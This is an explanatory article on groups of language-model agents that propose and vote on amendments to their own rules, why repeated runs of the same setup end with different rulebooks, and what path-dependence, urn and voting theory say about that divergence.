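# How groups of language-model agents amend their own rules by vote, and why repeated runs end with different rules

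## How a group of language-model agents makes and changes its own rules

Since about 2024, researchers have been building small societies of language-model agents that write their own rules. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in some environment, with a prompt, a set of tools and usually a memory. All the agents in a group read the same constitution (the group's written rules, including any rule on how the rules may change), and they can propose amendments to it and vote on them. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, gave six agents a game about money and a blank constitution, with a vote every ten turns. One run ended with rules requiring penalties, redistribution and a minimum contribution, and another run of the same set-up ended with none of those. It is hard to say why groups that start alike end with different rules, partly because "start alike"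 can mean several things.

### The amendment loop

Niranjani and colleagues published their prompts, so their version is the easiest to follow. Each agent's prompt has a slot for the constitution, which is empty at the start. Before acting, the agent reads the rules of the game, its own standing and whatever is in the slot. Every ten turns, each agent gets a separate lawmaking prompt with the current constitution, a summary of the simulation so far and a count of its own contributions. It can then skip the round or submit up to two amendments, each of which adds, modifies or repeals a rule. An amendment is a form with a name for the rule, the guidance that agents will read word for word, a one-line summary, a priority number and a justification.

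The next stage is ratification, in which the agents vote on which proposals become binding rules. Every agent sees the agenda, an ordered list of the proposals that have reached a vote, and answers yea, nay or abstain on each one, with a short reason. If a proposal gets more yeas than nays, it passes and its text goes into the slot in every agent's prompt. Play then resumes.

After a new rule passes, the agents read it both when they act and when they write their next proposals, so the result of each vote is part of the input to the next. A 40-turn game has four of these votes and an 80-turn game has eight, which gives agents time to amend rules they passed earlier. One group that did so finished with a rule named "Minimum Contribution Requirement Revised", whose summary describes lowering the mandatory minimum to 1% of a player's wealth. A group that had never adopted a minimum would have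 had none to lower, and its later proposals would presumably have been different.

### Two test games

In a public goods game, each player gets some money every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally among all players, whatever they put in. Niranjani and colleagues used six players, 10 tokens each and a factor of 1.5. If all six put in everything, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and each player gets 15. If one player keeps its tokens, the pool grows only to 75, every player gets 12.5 from it, and the free-rider ends the round with 22.5. Each token put into the pool becomes 1.5 tokens for the group, but only 1.5/6 = 0.25 goes back to the player who gave it. With *n* players and a factor *m*, this dilemma exists whenever *m* lies between 1 and *n*. The game also allows costly punishment, in which each token a player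 spends takes 3 from another player. If each of the five contributors spends one token on the free-rider, the contributors drop from 12.5 to 11.5 and the free-rider drops from 22.5 to 7.5, which is less than the 15 it would have had by contributing. But each contributor would do better by leaving the punishment to the other four. In this version of the game, a program called the overseer also eliminates the poorest player every ten rounds, so a player who contributes when others don't can be eliminated for it.

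The shared fishery is about a resource that can run out. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five agents beside a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish, a set-up that extends an earlier simulation called GovSim. Whatever the agents leave in the water doubles before the next round, up to the lake's capacity:

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

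A full lake can therefore sustain a catch of 50 units every round, and the five agents need only 35 in total, 7 each. If they take 60 a round, 40 units remain and breed back to 80, then 20 remain and breed back to 40, and the third round empties the lake. An agent that catches too little draws on its savings, and when those run out it leaves the game permanently. Rehm also ran harsher versions, the harshest with a lake capacity of 56. The sustainable catch there is 28, exactly enough for four of the five agents. No fishing quota can support all five indefinitely, so unless the group gets resources from outside the lake or shrinks, an agent will eventually run out of savings.

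### Choices that every designer has to make

The simulations differ in who may propose a rule change. In the public goods game every agent can, and in the fishery each agent can propose one law per round. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulated town of ten agents that runs for 15 days, an agent has to walk to the town hall before it can draft a proposal or vote. *Project Sid* (2024), a Minecraft simulation from the company Altera, is the most restrictive. Twenty-five agents paid taxes and voted, but a single "election manager" agent wrote the amendments, using comments the others had sent in. After the vote, another model call rewrote the constitution to fit the result, so even a popular suggestion was reworded twice before it became a rule.

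Whether an amendment passes depends on the threshold and on which agents count toward it. Under the rule of Niranjani and colleagues, which counts only the ballots cast, a proposal with one yes vote and five abstentions would pass. Akkil and colleagues require 70% approval but describe the threshold in two ways. In their account of the platform, it is 70% of the eligible agents present at the town hall. In Article 1 of the constitution that the agents read, it is 70% of all agents. With ten agents alive and five in the room, a proposal needs four yes votes under the first wording and seven under the second, where an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Since Article 1 is part of the constitution, the agents could, at least on paper, vote to change the threshold. Rehm tried both simple majority voting and a dictator who enacts laws without a vote.

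Debate before the vote is optional. Niranjani and colleagues switched it off, so their agents proposed and voted straight away, although they could message one another during play. The agents in the fishery discuss possible rules before they write any. The town has no fixed debate stage, but its agents talk often, and one role's description tells its agent to lobby others face to face before votes. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent economies, sets out a sequence of proposal, deliberation, consensus and approval, though Rehm notes that it reports no completed evaluation. Debate could plausibly make the rules more alike across repeated runs, if the agents reach the same obvious answer each time, or less alike, if whoever speaks first sways the rest.

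The most important difference between these systems is whether software enforces the rules or the agents can choose whether to follow them. In the experiments of Niranjani and colleagues, agents read the rules and decided whether to comply. One group adopted a rule under which contributions outside a permitted range would be "automatically adjusted", but nothing in the simulation adjusted them. Agents can still follow rules that aren't enforced. *Project Sid* had no police, but its agents deposited about 20% of their inventory when the rate in the constitution was 20%. In one run, a vote cut the rate to 5–10%, and deposits fell to 9%. Deposits stayed flat in control runs, where the constitution stayed fixed whatever the agents wanted. This is decent evidence that the text itself changed behaviour, though four runs per condition are too few to make it overwhelming.

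In Rehm's fishery, the software enforces the laws. Each law is a short Python program, which the software tests on a copy of the world before the vote and then runs every round. If an agent catches more than the legal limit, the software confiscates the excess, all of it by default. In the town of Akkil and colleagues, the software enforces only some decisions. The tool for stealing works even though theft is illegal, but a successful proposal can reallocate shared resources or impose a sanction on a particular agent.

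It helps to distinguish rules, norms and institutions. A rule is a line in the constitution. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect of one another, whether or not it is written down. The 20% tax was a rule; if the Minecraft agents had kept paying it after a repeal because each expected the others to pay, it would have been a norm. A rule that everyone ignores is not a norm. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes what members do, such as the tax together with its collection seasons, its community chests and the agent who runs the elections. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of language-model agents with older multi-agent systems, describes a move from rigid, logic-based rules towards principles in ordinary language that guide an agent before it acts. Most voted constitutions fit that description. The fishery's coded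 laws resemble the older approach, except that the agents write the code.

The systems also differ in how much their agents remember. Niranjani and colleagues gave each agent a conversation memory of 25 messages, so by the end of a 40-turn game the agents can probably no longer see the opening rounds, though the constitution remains. Later prompts include an amendment's guidance but not its justification, which is a separate field, so a rule can remain after any record of why the group wanted it is gone. In the fishery, each agent writes down a memory of every round. The town keeps the most extensive records, with an event log that agents can search, diaries that they write, and a file on each agent's relations with every other agent, including trust and past conflicts. A longer memory lets early events affect later votes in more ways, including through grudges.

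### Runs, seeds and temperature

A run is one complete simulation. A replicate is another run of the same configuration, which researchers do to see how much the outcome varies. They usually label each replicate by its seed, the number that fixes the run's random draws, such as where resources lie on a map.

Using the same seed does not necessarily make a model write the same text, especially when the model runs on someone else's server. Niranjani and colleagues' results include an example. They ran the public goods game with voting twice on the same ten seeds and with the same factor of 1.5, once for their main comparison and once as the baseline for a later test. On their stability score, which combines productivity, survival and conflict, seed 42 fell from 0.396 in the first run to 0.327 in the second, while seed 45 rose from 0.328 to 0.401. Their description mentions no change in configuration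 between the two runs.

Some of that variation is deliberate. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and these agents played at 1.0 and deliberated at 0.7. At temperature 0 a model takes the likeliest word each time, but a hosted model often still produces different text on different runs. This happens because computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model scores every candidate for the next word by adding up many products, and a busy server handles requests in batches whose size can change the order in which the chip adds. The same candidate usually still scores highest, but when two are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it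 writes afterwards depends on that word. The provider may also change its hardware or update the model, and a routing service such as OpenRouter, which Niranjani and colleagues used, can send two identical requests to different hosts.

Small differences in a model's output matter little in an ordinary chat, but when a group votes on its rules, one agent's slightly different proposal can be adopted and end up in six prompts.

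### Three meanings of "identical starting conditions"

In the strictest sense, a repeated run is an exact rerun, in which the researcher repeats everything they control, including the prompts, model, settings and seed. Any remaining differences come from chance and whatever the group does to magnify it. Ordinary replicates are looser because the seed changes. The two public goods game runs that ended with different rulebooks were ordinary replicates, though close to exact reruns. The random environmental draws that Niranjani and colleagues list, such as resource positions and starting endowments, belong to their other two games, so the seed seems to affect only the sampling of words in this one.

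People also call two texts identical when they have the same content in different words. Rehm put one law, which would remove a member from the fishery at some later date, to voters in two forms. With a one-sentence summary, 74.3% of ballots approved it. With the full source code instead, 35.4% did, though the law and the state of the lake were the same. The code spells out details that the summary condenses, so the voters did not have quite the same information, but this is true of nearly every paraphrase. A researcher who tidies up a prompt between two batches of runs has changed the starting conditions, even if no human reader would notice.

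In the third usage, the world stays the same but the model changes. Akkil and colleagues gave the same town, roles and five-article constitution to five populations. In four of them, all ten agents ran on one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed models. They report that identical starting conditions led to vastly divergent outcomes, but the agents themselves differed from the start. Even their prompts differed slightly, because the template includes a line telling each agent which model powers its brain. They also ran each configuration several times and found that its broad outcome held, which suggests that the model, rather than chance events during a run, caused the differences. It is harder to judge how much runs of the same configuration differed in detail, because the published figures show one representative run per world.

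Most of the confusion about divergence comes from mixing up these meanings. When a report claims that identical agent societies ended up with different laws, the difference could come from rounding error, a reworded ballot or a change of vendor, each of which needs a different explanation. Path dependence, where the order of early events determines the final outcome, becomes a serious candidate only if the groups still end up with different rules after researchers have held the wording and the model fixed.

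## What theory says about when identical starts lead to different rules

### The meaning of path dependence

Much of the theory comes from economists who wanted to know why some technologies win without being the best available. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on where it ends. His example was the typewriter keyboard, whose keys the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged until the typebars jammed less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with roughly this layout, and rival makers soon offered more sensible ones. But typists learned touch typing on the QWERTY machines that the Remington company sold. Employers then wanted machines that typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to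 learn QWERTY too. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, although newer designs no longer needed it to prevent jams. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed that QWERTY was a bad standard, but an outcome can be path-dependent without being bad.

Political scientists borrowed the idea and broadened it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a broad usage, in which earlier events affect later ones, from a narrow one, in which each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more likely because switching gets harder. He uses the narrow one because the broad one comes close to saying only that history matters. A constitution can be path dependent in only the broad sense. For example, if agents dislike a harsh penalty rule so much that they repeal it and never try penalties again,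 the rule has affected later ones by making penalties less likely.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gave more exact definitions, separating the effect of the past on the next outcome from its effect on the long-run distribution of outcomes. Suppose that a group votes repeatedly on a minimum contribution. At each vote, a group without the rule adopts it with probability 0.3, and a group with the rule repeals it with probability 0.1. In the long run, any such group has the rule 75% of the time (0.3/0.4), whatever it started with. After four votes, a group that started with the rule has a 78% chance of having it, compared with 65% for a group that started without it. After eight votes, the gap is under two percentage points. Yet at any late moment, two of these groups have different rules 37.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the final rulebooks could easily mistake this for path dependence,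 even though both groups are moving back and forth between the same two states.

The general result is called the ergodic theorem. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed chances of moving between them, and a way to get from any state to any other, it has a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on where it started. So history can matter in the long run only if at least one of these conditions fails. There are several plausible ways they could fail in groups of agents. In the public goods game of Niranjani and colleagues, no vote can bring back a player that the overseer has eliminated. An amendment that changes the voting threshold also changes the odds for every later amendment. And ordinary language allows so many possible rules that a group with four or eight votes will try only a few of them.

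### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws matter a lot, because a red ball on the first draw raises the chance of red on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

The chance of drawing red, red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The chance of blue, red, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Four different orders contain exactly three reds, so the chance of three reds in four draws is 4/20, or 1/5. The same calculation gives 1/5 for zero, one, two and four reds. After *n* draws, each possible number of reds has probability 1/(*n* + 1), so the long-run share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The share in each urn converges, but the value it converges to varies between urns. Two urns end up 1/3 apart on average, which is the average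 distance between two random points on a line of length 1. Tosses of a fair coin don't depend on earlier tosses, and their share of heads converges to 1/2 in every run.

| Draws or tosses | Average gap between two urns | Average gap between two coins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.006 |

The gap is the difference in the share of red draws, or of heads. Parallel-worlds experiments, which run copies of one population side by side, measure unpredictability in much the same way. The first two rows are a concern because the public goods games have four or eight votes. With so few votes, a researcher with a handful of runs would struggle to tell feedback from coin tosses.

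The urn's starting contents also matter. With ten red and ten blue balls, the first few draws barely change the odds, and the average long-run gap between two urns falls to about 0.12. A language model with a strong tendency to treat certain rules as fair may resemble this fuller urn. In groups that use such a model, earlier votes would still influence later ones, but the groups would drift less far apart.

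Feedback is also hard to infer from outcomes alone. *Polya's Urn*, an online proof of the equal-likelihood result, treats the urn as a coin with a hidden bias, drawn at random before the first toss. Any given sequence of colours is equally likely under the urn and the coin, so the colours can't show which one produced them. An agent group could have a similar hidden bias if a routing service sent all of one run's requests to a host with a slightly different version of the model. The group's votes would then lean one way from the beginning, without any early vote influencing a later one. To tell whether early votes do influence later ones, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by forcing a different result in the first vote and checking whether the later votes change.

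Page pointed out that the urn, often used as the main example of path dependence, isn't strictly path-dependent, because only the number of balls of each colour affects the next draw, not the order in which they arrived. He called this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". Which kind of dependence a group of agents shows depends on what the agents remember. If they see only the current constitution, any two histories that produced the same text give the same odds at the next vote. If they also remember who voted against whom, the order of events can matter. Either kind of dependence can leave two runs with different rules, provided the early events have a lasting effect.

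Feedback doesn't always make early differences last. If we add a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, every urn converges to half red and half blue. Something similar could happen if each redistribution rule made the richer agents lobby harder against the next one. Self-reinforcement can also favour one side so strongly that it always wins. Page gives the example of petrol, steam and electric cars, which all got better and cheaper as they spread. He thought petrol would win almost every rerun of history, because a farmer can carry it in a can. If a model strongly favours one kind of rule, its groups may likewise all reach that rule, though by different routes.

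### Chaos and lock-in

A chaotic system is deterministic and sensitive to its initial conditions, though people often apply the term more loosely to simulations that diverge. An exact repeat of the start always gives the same end, but a tiny change to the start grows. If a difference of 0.001 doubles at every step, it passes 1 after ten steps. Page contrasted this sensitivity with early path dependence, in which early random outcomes shift the odds of later ones without fixing them. In common law, for example, courts usually follow precedent but sometimes overturn it. A model at temperature 0 comes close to the chaotic case when its runs differ only in how a busy server rounds its sums. Agents at temperature 1.0 get fresh randomness with every word, so starting them identically doesn't remove the variation.

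Lock-in describes how hard it is to leave an outcome. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's favourite starts out worth 3 points more than the alternative, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 point to its value. While the two technologies are within three adoptions of each other, nobody has a reason to abandon their favourite, so the difference in adoptions is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each buyer. Once one technology leads by four, which takes 16 buyers on average, even buyers who prefer the other one choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. A small subsidy to the losing technology would no longer help. The later journal version, *Competing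 Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

Rules have much in common with technologies of this kind. David (1994) argued in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that experience gives people consistent expectations of one another, which let them coordinate without central direction. An agent that expects the other five to contribute 20% may do badly by trying something else alone, even if all six would prefer a different rate. Still, a process can be path-dependent without locking anyone in. Crouch and Farrell (2002) noted in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?* that alternative paths remain possible in the original urn model. For example, an urn that is 90% red still gives a blue ball one time in ten. They argued that people can use these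 alternative paths when they see a need for change.

Page also described a model closer to lawmaking, in which a decision-maker considers proposals one at a time and cannot undo an approval. Each proposal has its own value, plus or minus its effects on the proposals already in force. A different order can therefore produce different rules, even when the agents, the proposals and their values are the same. Suppose a minimum contribution is worth 4 to the group and a system of voluntary pledges is worth 5, but having both reduces their total value by 6 because they interfere with each other. If the minimum comes up first, the group approves it and then rejects pledges, which would now add 5 − 6 = −1. If pledges come up first, the group approves them and rejects the minimum for the same reason.

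The order of proposals matters in this example partly because the two rules conflict. Page proved that if proposals only ever help one another, and the decision-maker can go back to rejected ones, some way of deciding gives the best set regardless of order. Order also matters because approval is permanent there. Most agent groups can modify or repeal a rule, so the group with the minimum could gain a point by replacing it with pledges, provided an agent thought to propose it.

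### When the order of votes decides the policy

The order of votes can affect the outcome even when every agent has fixed preferences and no self-reinforcing process is at work. For example, three agents might be choosing a tax rate. From best to worst, Ana ranks the options 5%, 10%, 20%, and Ben ranks them 10%, 20%, 5%. Cleo ranks them 20%, 5%, 10%, perhaps because she wants either a properly funded pool or almost no tax. Ana and Cleo prefer 5% to 10%, Ana and Ben prefer 10% to 20%, and Ben and Cleo prefer 20% to 5%. Every rate loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

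If the group holds one vote between two rates and then puts the winner against the remaining rate, the agenda settles the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% against 10% | 5% | 5% against 20% | 20% |
| 10% against 20% | 10% | 10% against 5% | 5% |
| 20% against 5% | 20% | 20% against 10% | 10% |

Whichever rate enters the voting last wins. Two runs with the same set of agent preferences could therefore adopt different taxes because a different agent happened to submit its proposal first in each.

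A group that votes on amendments to an existing rule can cycle through the same versions indefinitely. In one such cycle, a majority cuts a 20% tax to 10%, then to 5%, then raises it back to 20%. With one amendment per session, the tax is 10% after four sessions and 5% after eight. The final tax therefore depends on how long the simulation runs, which is a reason to look at the rule's whole history and not only its last version.

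The circle disappears if preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie on a line, each voter has a favourite point, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Cleo breaks this condition, because 10% lies between 5% and 20% and she likes it least. If she ranked the rates 20%, 10%, 5% instead, 10% would beat both of the others and win under any of the three orders. This is an example of the median-voter result, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. With six or ten voters, ties can leave a small range of unbeaten options. The result assumes that agents vote by their real preferences and that somebody proposes the median option. The order of votes then no longer affects the outcome, but a missing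 proposal still can.

Most rulebooks have more than one dimension. A group may have to choose a minimum contribution, a penalty and a degree of redistribution together, and then there is usually no majority winner, meaning an option that beats or ties with every other in head-to-head votes. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when no such option exists, and each voter prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite point in a space of two or more dimensions, whoever controls the agenda can get from any outcome to any other through a chain of majority votes.

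Suppose the three agents are dividing 100 tokens, starting with 34 for Ana, 33 for Ben and 33 for Cleo. Ana and Ben vote to change the split to 50, 50 and 0. Ben and Cleo then replace that with 0, 60 and 40. Finally, Ana and Cleo vote for 1, 0 and 99, since each gets more than before. Three majority votes have moved the group from a nearly equal split to one in which Cleo has almost everything.

McKelvey's theorem describes what an agenda-setter could do and gives no probabilities. It assumes that voters consider only the current choice, but Ben might foresee in the second vote what will happen to his 60 tokens. Language models may also propose mostly moderate rules, which would keep a group within a small part of the space of possible rules. Still, the theorem shows that we can't assume majority voting will pull every run back to the same compromise.

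### Thresholds and near-unanimous votes

Chance can also decide whether a proposal passes. Suppose that ten agents each approve a proposal with independent probability 0.6. The chance that at least *k* of them approve is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(10, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(10 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 10,

where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents from ten. A simple majority needs six approvals, and the proposal passes with probability 0.63. A 70% threshold needs seven, and the probability falls to 0.38. One extra vote turns a likely success into a likely failure.

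Procedural details can have effects of a similar size. In Akkil and colleagues' simulated town, Article 1 makes the proposer's vote implicit. If this means the proposer automatically counts as a yes, a proposal needs six more yes votes from the other nine agents, and its chance of passing at the 70% threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.48.

If a proposal passes with probability *p*, two replicates that vote on it reach different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 46% under simple majority and 47% at the 70% threshold. The stricter rule therefore makes adoption much rarer here but hardly changes how often two runs disagree. With four separate proposals under simple majority, two runs adopt exactly the same set only 8% of the time. This calculation includes no path dependence, because the votes don't influence one another. Any index of divergence between runs needs a baseline like this,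 or it will count ordinary voting noise as path dependence.

Independence is a strong assumption for agents that share a model. If all ten always voted alike, the proposal would pass with probability 0.6 at any threshold. Real agents have different prompts and positions, so their votes are presumably somewhere between independent and identical. The threshold matters less as their votes become more alike.

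Random variation in the vote count matters much less when agents approve nearly everything. If each agent approves with probability 0.95, a proposal passes the 70% threshold in 99.9% of runs, and two replicate runs disagree about it in roughly one of every 490 pairs. Differences between the final rulebooks must then come almost entirely from differences in the agenda. A researcher who sees near-unanimous votes should therefore spend more time on where the proposals came from than on the ballots.

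### Rules that govern their own amendment

Many constitutions let members change the voting procedure, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. In Nomic, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, players take turns proposing changes to the rules, and the other players vote on each one. They can change the scoring, the way to win, the voting rule and even the rule that players must obey the rules. Suber's starting set has mutable and immutable rules. Players can change an immutable rule, but they first have to make it mutable.

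Long-running games of Nomic differ in how they treat their old rules. Players of Agora, an online version, have kept their game going since 1993. In BlogNomic, another version, each win ends the current "dynasty" and the players go back to a few core rules, which removes most of the accumulated legislation and much of the influence of early votes.

Lawyers call a rule entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary rule. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for buildings run by AI agents, includes entrenchment in its definition of a constitution. Under this definition, constitutional rules also bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern how agents may make, amend and repeal lower rules such as tariffs and access rights. The town's Article 1 isn't entrenched, because amending it takes the same 70% vote as anything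 else.

Entrenchment can also fail because of a badly chosen amendment rule. A conference poster by Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021) gives an example in which ordinary decisions need two-thirds of the voters but a simple majority can change that requirement. If nine of 15 voters want a policy, they are one vote short. But they can first vote to lower the threshold to three-fifths, and then pass the policy with nine votes. The town avoids this problem because its 70% rule also applies to changes to the rule itself.

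How a group should choose its first voting rule is a harder problem, because voting on it would already require a voting rule. *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) avoids this regress by starting from principles that the members might all accept. Every proposal must be either accepted or rejected. Additional approval never causes a proposal to fail, and it doesn't matter which agents approve. Two proposals can't both pass if they are incompatible, meaning that no agent may approve both. These principles imply a threshold above one half, since otherwise two separate halves of the group could pass contradictory rules. The last principle is that the group should start with the lowest permissible threshold, which gives simple majority. The procedure of Niranjani and colleagues, which ignores abstentions, doesn't meet the condition on incompatible proposals,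 because two contradictory amendments could each pass with a single yes vote.

Abramowitz and colleagues model a group whose members can amend the voting threshold itself and have single-peaked preferences over thresholds. A change has to pass under both the old threshold and the new one, so raising the threshold from 50% to 70% takes more than 70% of the members, and so does lowering it again. The paper describes this as an anti-hypocrisy condition, because a group can't adopt a high threshold with a vote that falls short of it.

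When a voting threshold also applies to changes to itself, a temporary shift in opinion can have a lasting effect. Suppose a group of ten agents starts with simple majority. A bad round convinces eight of them that rules should need more than 70% support, and they raise the threshold. Later, four of the eight change their minds, so six agents prefer 50% and four prefer 70%. The six can't restore the old threshold because they would need eight votes. A second group with the same final preferences but no bad round still has simple majority, because the four who prefer 70% don't have the six votes needed to raise it. Every later proposal with six or seven supporters will pass in the second group and fail in the first.

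High thresholds have another drawback. In *How to Amend a Constitution?*, Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon warned that amendment that is too easy leads to chaos, and that amendment that is too hard can also destabilise a society. Most formal work has covered only one level of self-reference. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) wrote that modellers still need better tools for systems that change the rules for changing their rules.

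### Where two runs can part

A rule affects what a group does only if an agent proposes it, the group ratifies it and the agents obey it. Two runs can diverge at any of these stages, and the explanations above apply to different stages.

Runs have the most room to differ in what agents propose. Six agents who can each propose two amendments per session can submit up to 12 per session and 48 over a four-session game, all in free text. An amendment that passes early changes what agents propose later, and one that nobody thinks of in a run can't pass in that run. Voting can also make runs diverge if a vote is close, if majority preferences form a cycle, or if one group has changed the threshold for passing amendments.

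Separating proposal, ratification and obedience helps show which stage most limits how often a rule works. Suppose agents propose a redistribution rule in 30% of runs, ratify it in 95% of the runs where they propose it, and obey it in 80% of the runs where they ratify it. The rule then works in 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 23% of runs. Making ratification certain would raise this only to 24%, while always proposing the rule would raise it to 76%. An experimenter could check which stage matters by giving one run's agenda to fresh voters. Any difference between runs that disappeared would have come from the proposals.

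Two groups with the same constitution behave differently if one follows it and the other doesn't, which can happen wherever agents are free to ignore the text. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* proposes leaving enforcement to a digital twin (a running computer model of the building) that is separate from the agents, but also notes that sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. For example, a fine has little effect on an agent that expects to be eliminated in the next round. A faulty sensor could also lead the digital twin to punish an agent that had obeyed. Groups with different rules can also end up with common pools that look the same, as when one group contributes 20% because a rule requires it and another does so out of habit.

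## Experiments in which agents vote on the rules of a game

Niranjani and colleagues ran their voting procedure ten times in each of three games and published a score for every run. They wanted to know whether agents do better under rules they have voted for or under rules found by an outside search. Their results also give some idea of how much groups can diverge when they start with the same model, the same prompts and a blank constitution, although they report much more about the scores than about the rules.

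### Three games and three sources of rules

All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and each game had six agents in two teams of three. Besides the public goods game, the agents played a gridworld game and a trading game. In the gridworld, agents gather wood, stone and gems on a six-by-six board and carry them to their team's building site. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can attack or steal from other agents. In the trading game, each agent starts with a private stock of goods, such as grain and timber, and can reach its private goal only by swapping with others. In all three games, the overseer removes the weakest agent every ten turns.

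The agents played each game under three conditions: with no constitution, with a constitution they voted on by simple majority and without debate, and with a fixed rulebook from an evolutionary search. In that search, which took place before the games began, a program repeatedly asked the same model to improve a rulebook, tried each version in a simulation and kept the better ones. With ten seeds for each combination of game and condition, there were 90 runs.

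The stability score of a run is

S = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. *P* is productivity, *V* is the share of agents that survive and *C* is conflict. In the public goods game, *P* is the players' average wealth as a fraction of what a player would earn over the whole game if everyone always contributed everything, and *C* is the share of the token budget that players spend on punishment. The overseer always removes four of the six players, so *V* is always 1/3 and adds 0.1 to every score.

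| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The searched rules beat the voted ones in the first two games (p < 0.001 in both), but the choice of rules made no detectable difference in trading. The evidence that voting is better than having no constitution is weaker. In the gridworld, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). In the public goods game, p is 0.004, just above the threshold of 0.0028 set by a standard correction for the paper's 18 comparisons.

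In the public goods game, a group that always contributes everything would score 0.475. The first player to leave has ten rounds of earnings, the second has 20, the third has 30 and the remaining three have 40. That averages 30 rounds out of a possible 40, so *P* is 0.75 and the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1. This assumes that the average includes players who have left, which fits the published results, since several runs under the searched rules score exactly 0.475. If nobody ever contributes, each player earns 10 tokens a round instead of 15, and the score is 0.35. Groups without a constitution scored slightly below 0.35, and the voting groups scored only slightly above it.

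### What happened when cooperation stopped paying

In a second batch of 90 runs, Niranjani and colleagues varied the factor by which the common pool grows. At 1.0, contributing neither creates nor destroys wealth. At 0.75, it destroys a quarter of every token contributed, so everyone does best if no one contributes. The searched rulebook, which the program had optimised for a factor of 1.5, stayed the same throughout. The last two columns give the scores that two extreme groups would get under the definition of *S*.

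| Factor | No constitution | Voted rules | Searched rules | Everyone contributes 10 | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.475 | 0.350 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.600 |

The searched rules fell from the best score to the worst, although their own score changed little. They require every player to contribute 10 tokens each round, and the players comply. The score is the players' wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned. The other groups overtook the searched rules because their players were free to contribute less.

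Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules track the incentives, because the voters can see which factor they are playing under. But groups with no constitution also saw the factor, and their score rose by 0.181 between factors of 1.5 and 0.75, compared with 0.156 for the voting groups. Most of the adjustment probably came from how the agents played rather than from the rules. The rules might have helped too, but the paper includes no rulebooks from the runs at 1.0 or 0.75, so a reader can't check whether those groups voted for lower contributions.

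### Why a fixed rulebook gives such similar results

In the public goods game, the scores of the voting groups had a standard deviation of 0.032, against 0.004 under the searched rules. Voting groups can differ for two reasons. They may end up with different rules, and agents may play differently even under the same rules. In symbols, where *R* is the rulebook,

Var(*S*) = average of Var(*S* given *R*) + Var(average *S* given *R*).

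All ten runs in the searched condition used the same rulebook, so the second term is necessarily zero. Niranjani and colleagues acknowledge that less varied results are expected when the rulebook is fixed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that search produces rules more consistently than voting does. Testing that would require repeating the search ten times and playing one game under each resulting rulebook. The paper also describes the searched rulebook as the one with the highest average over the same ten seeds used in the comparison, which probably inflates its results slightly.

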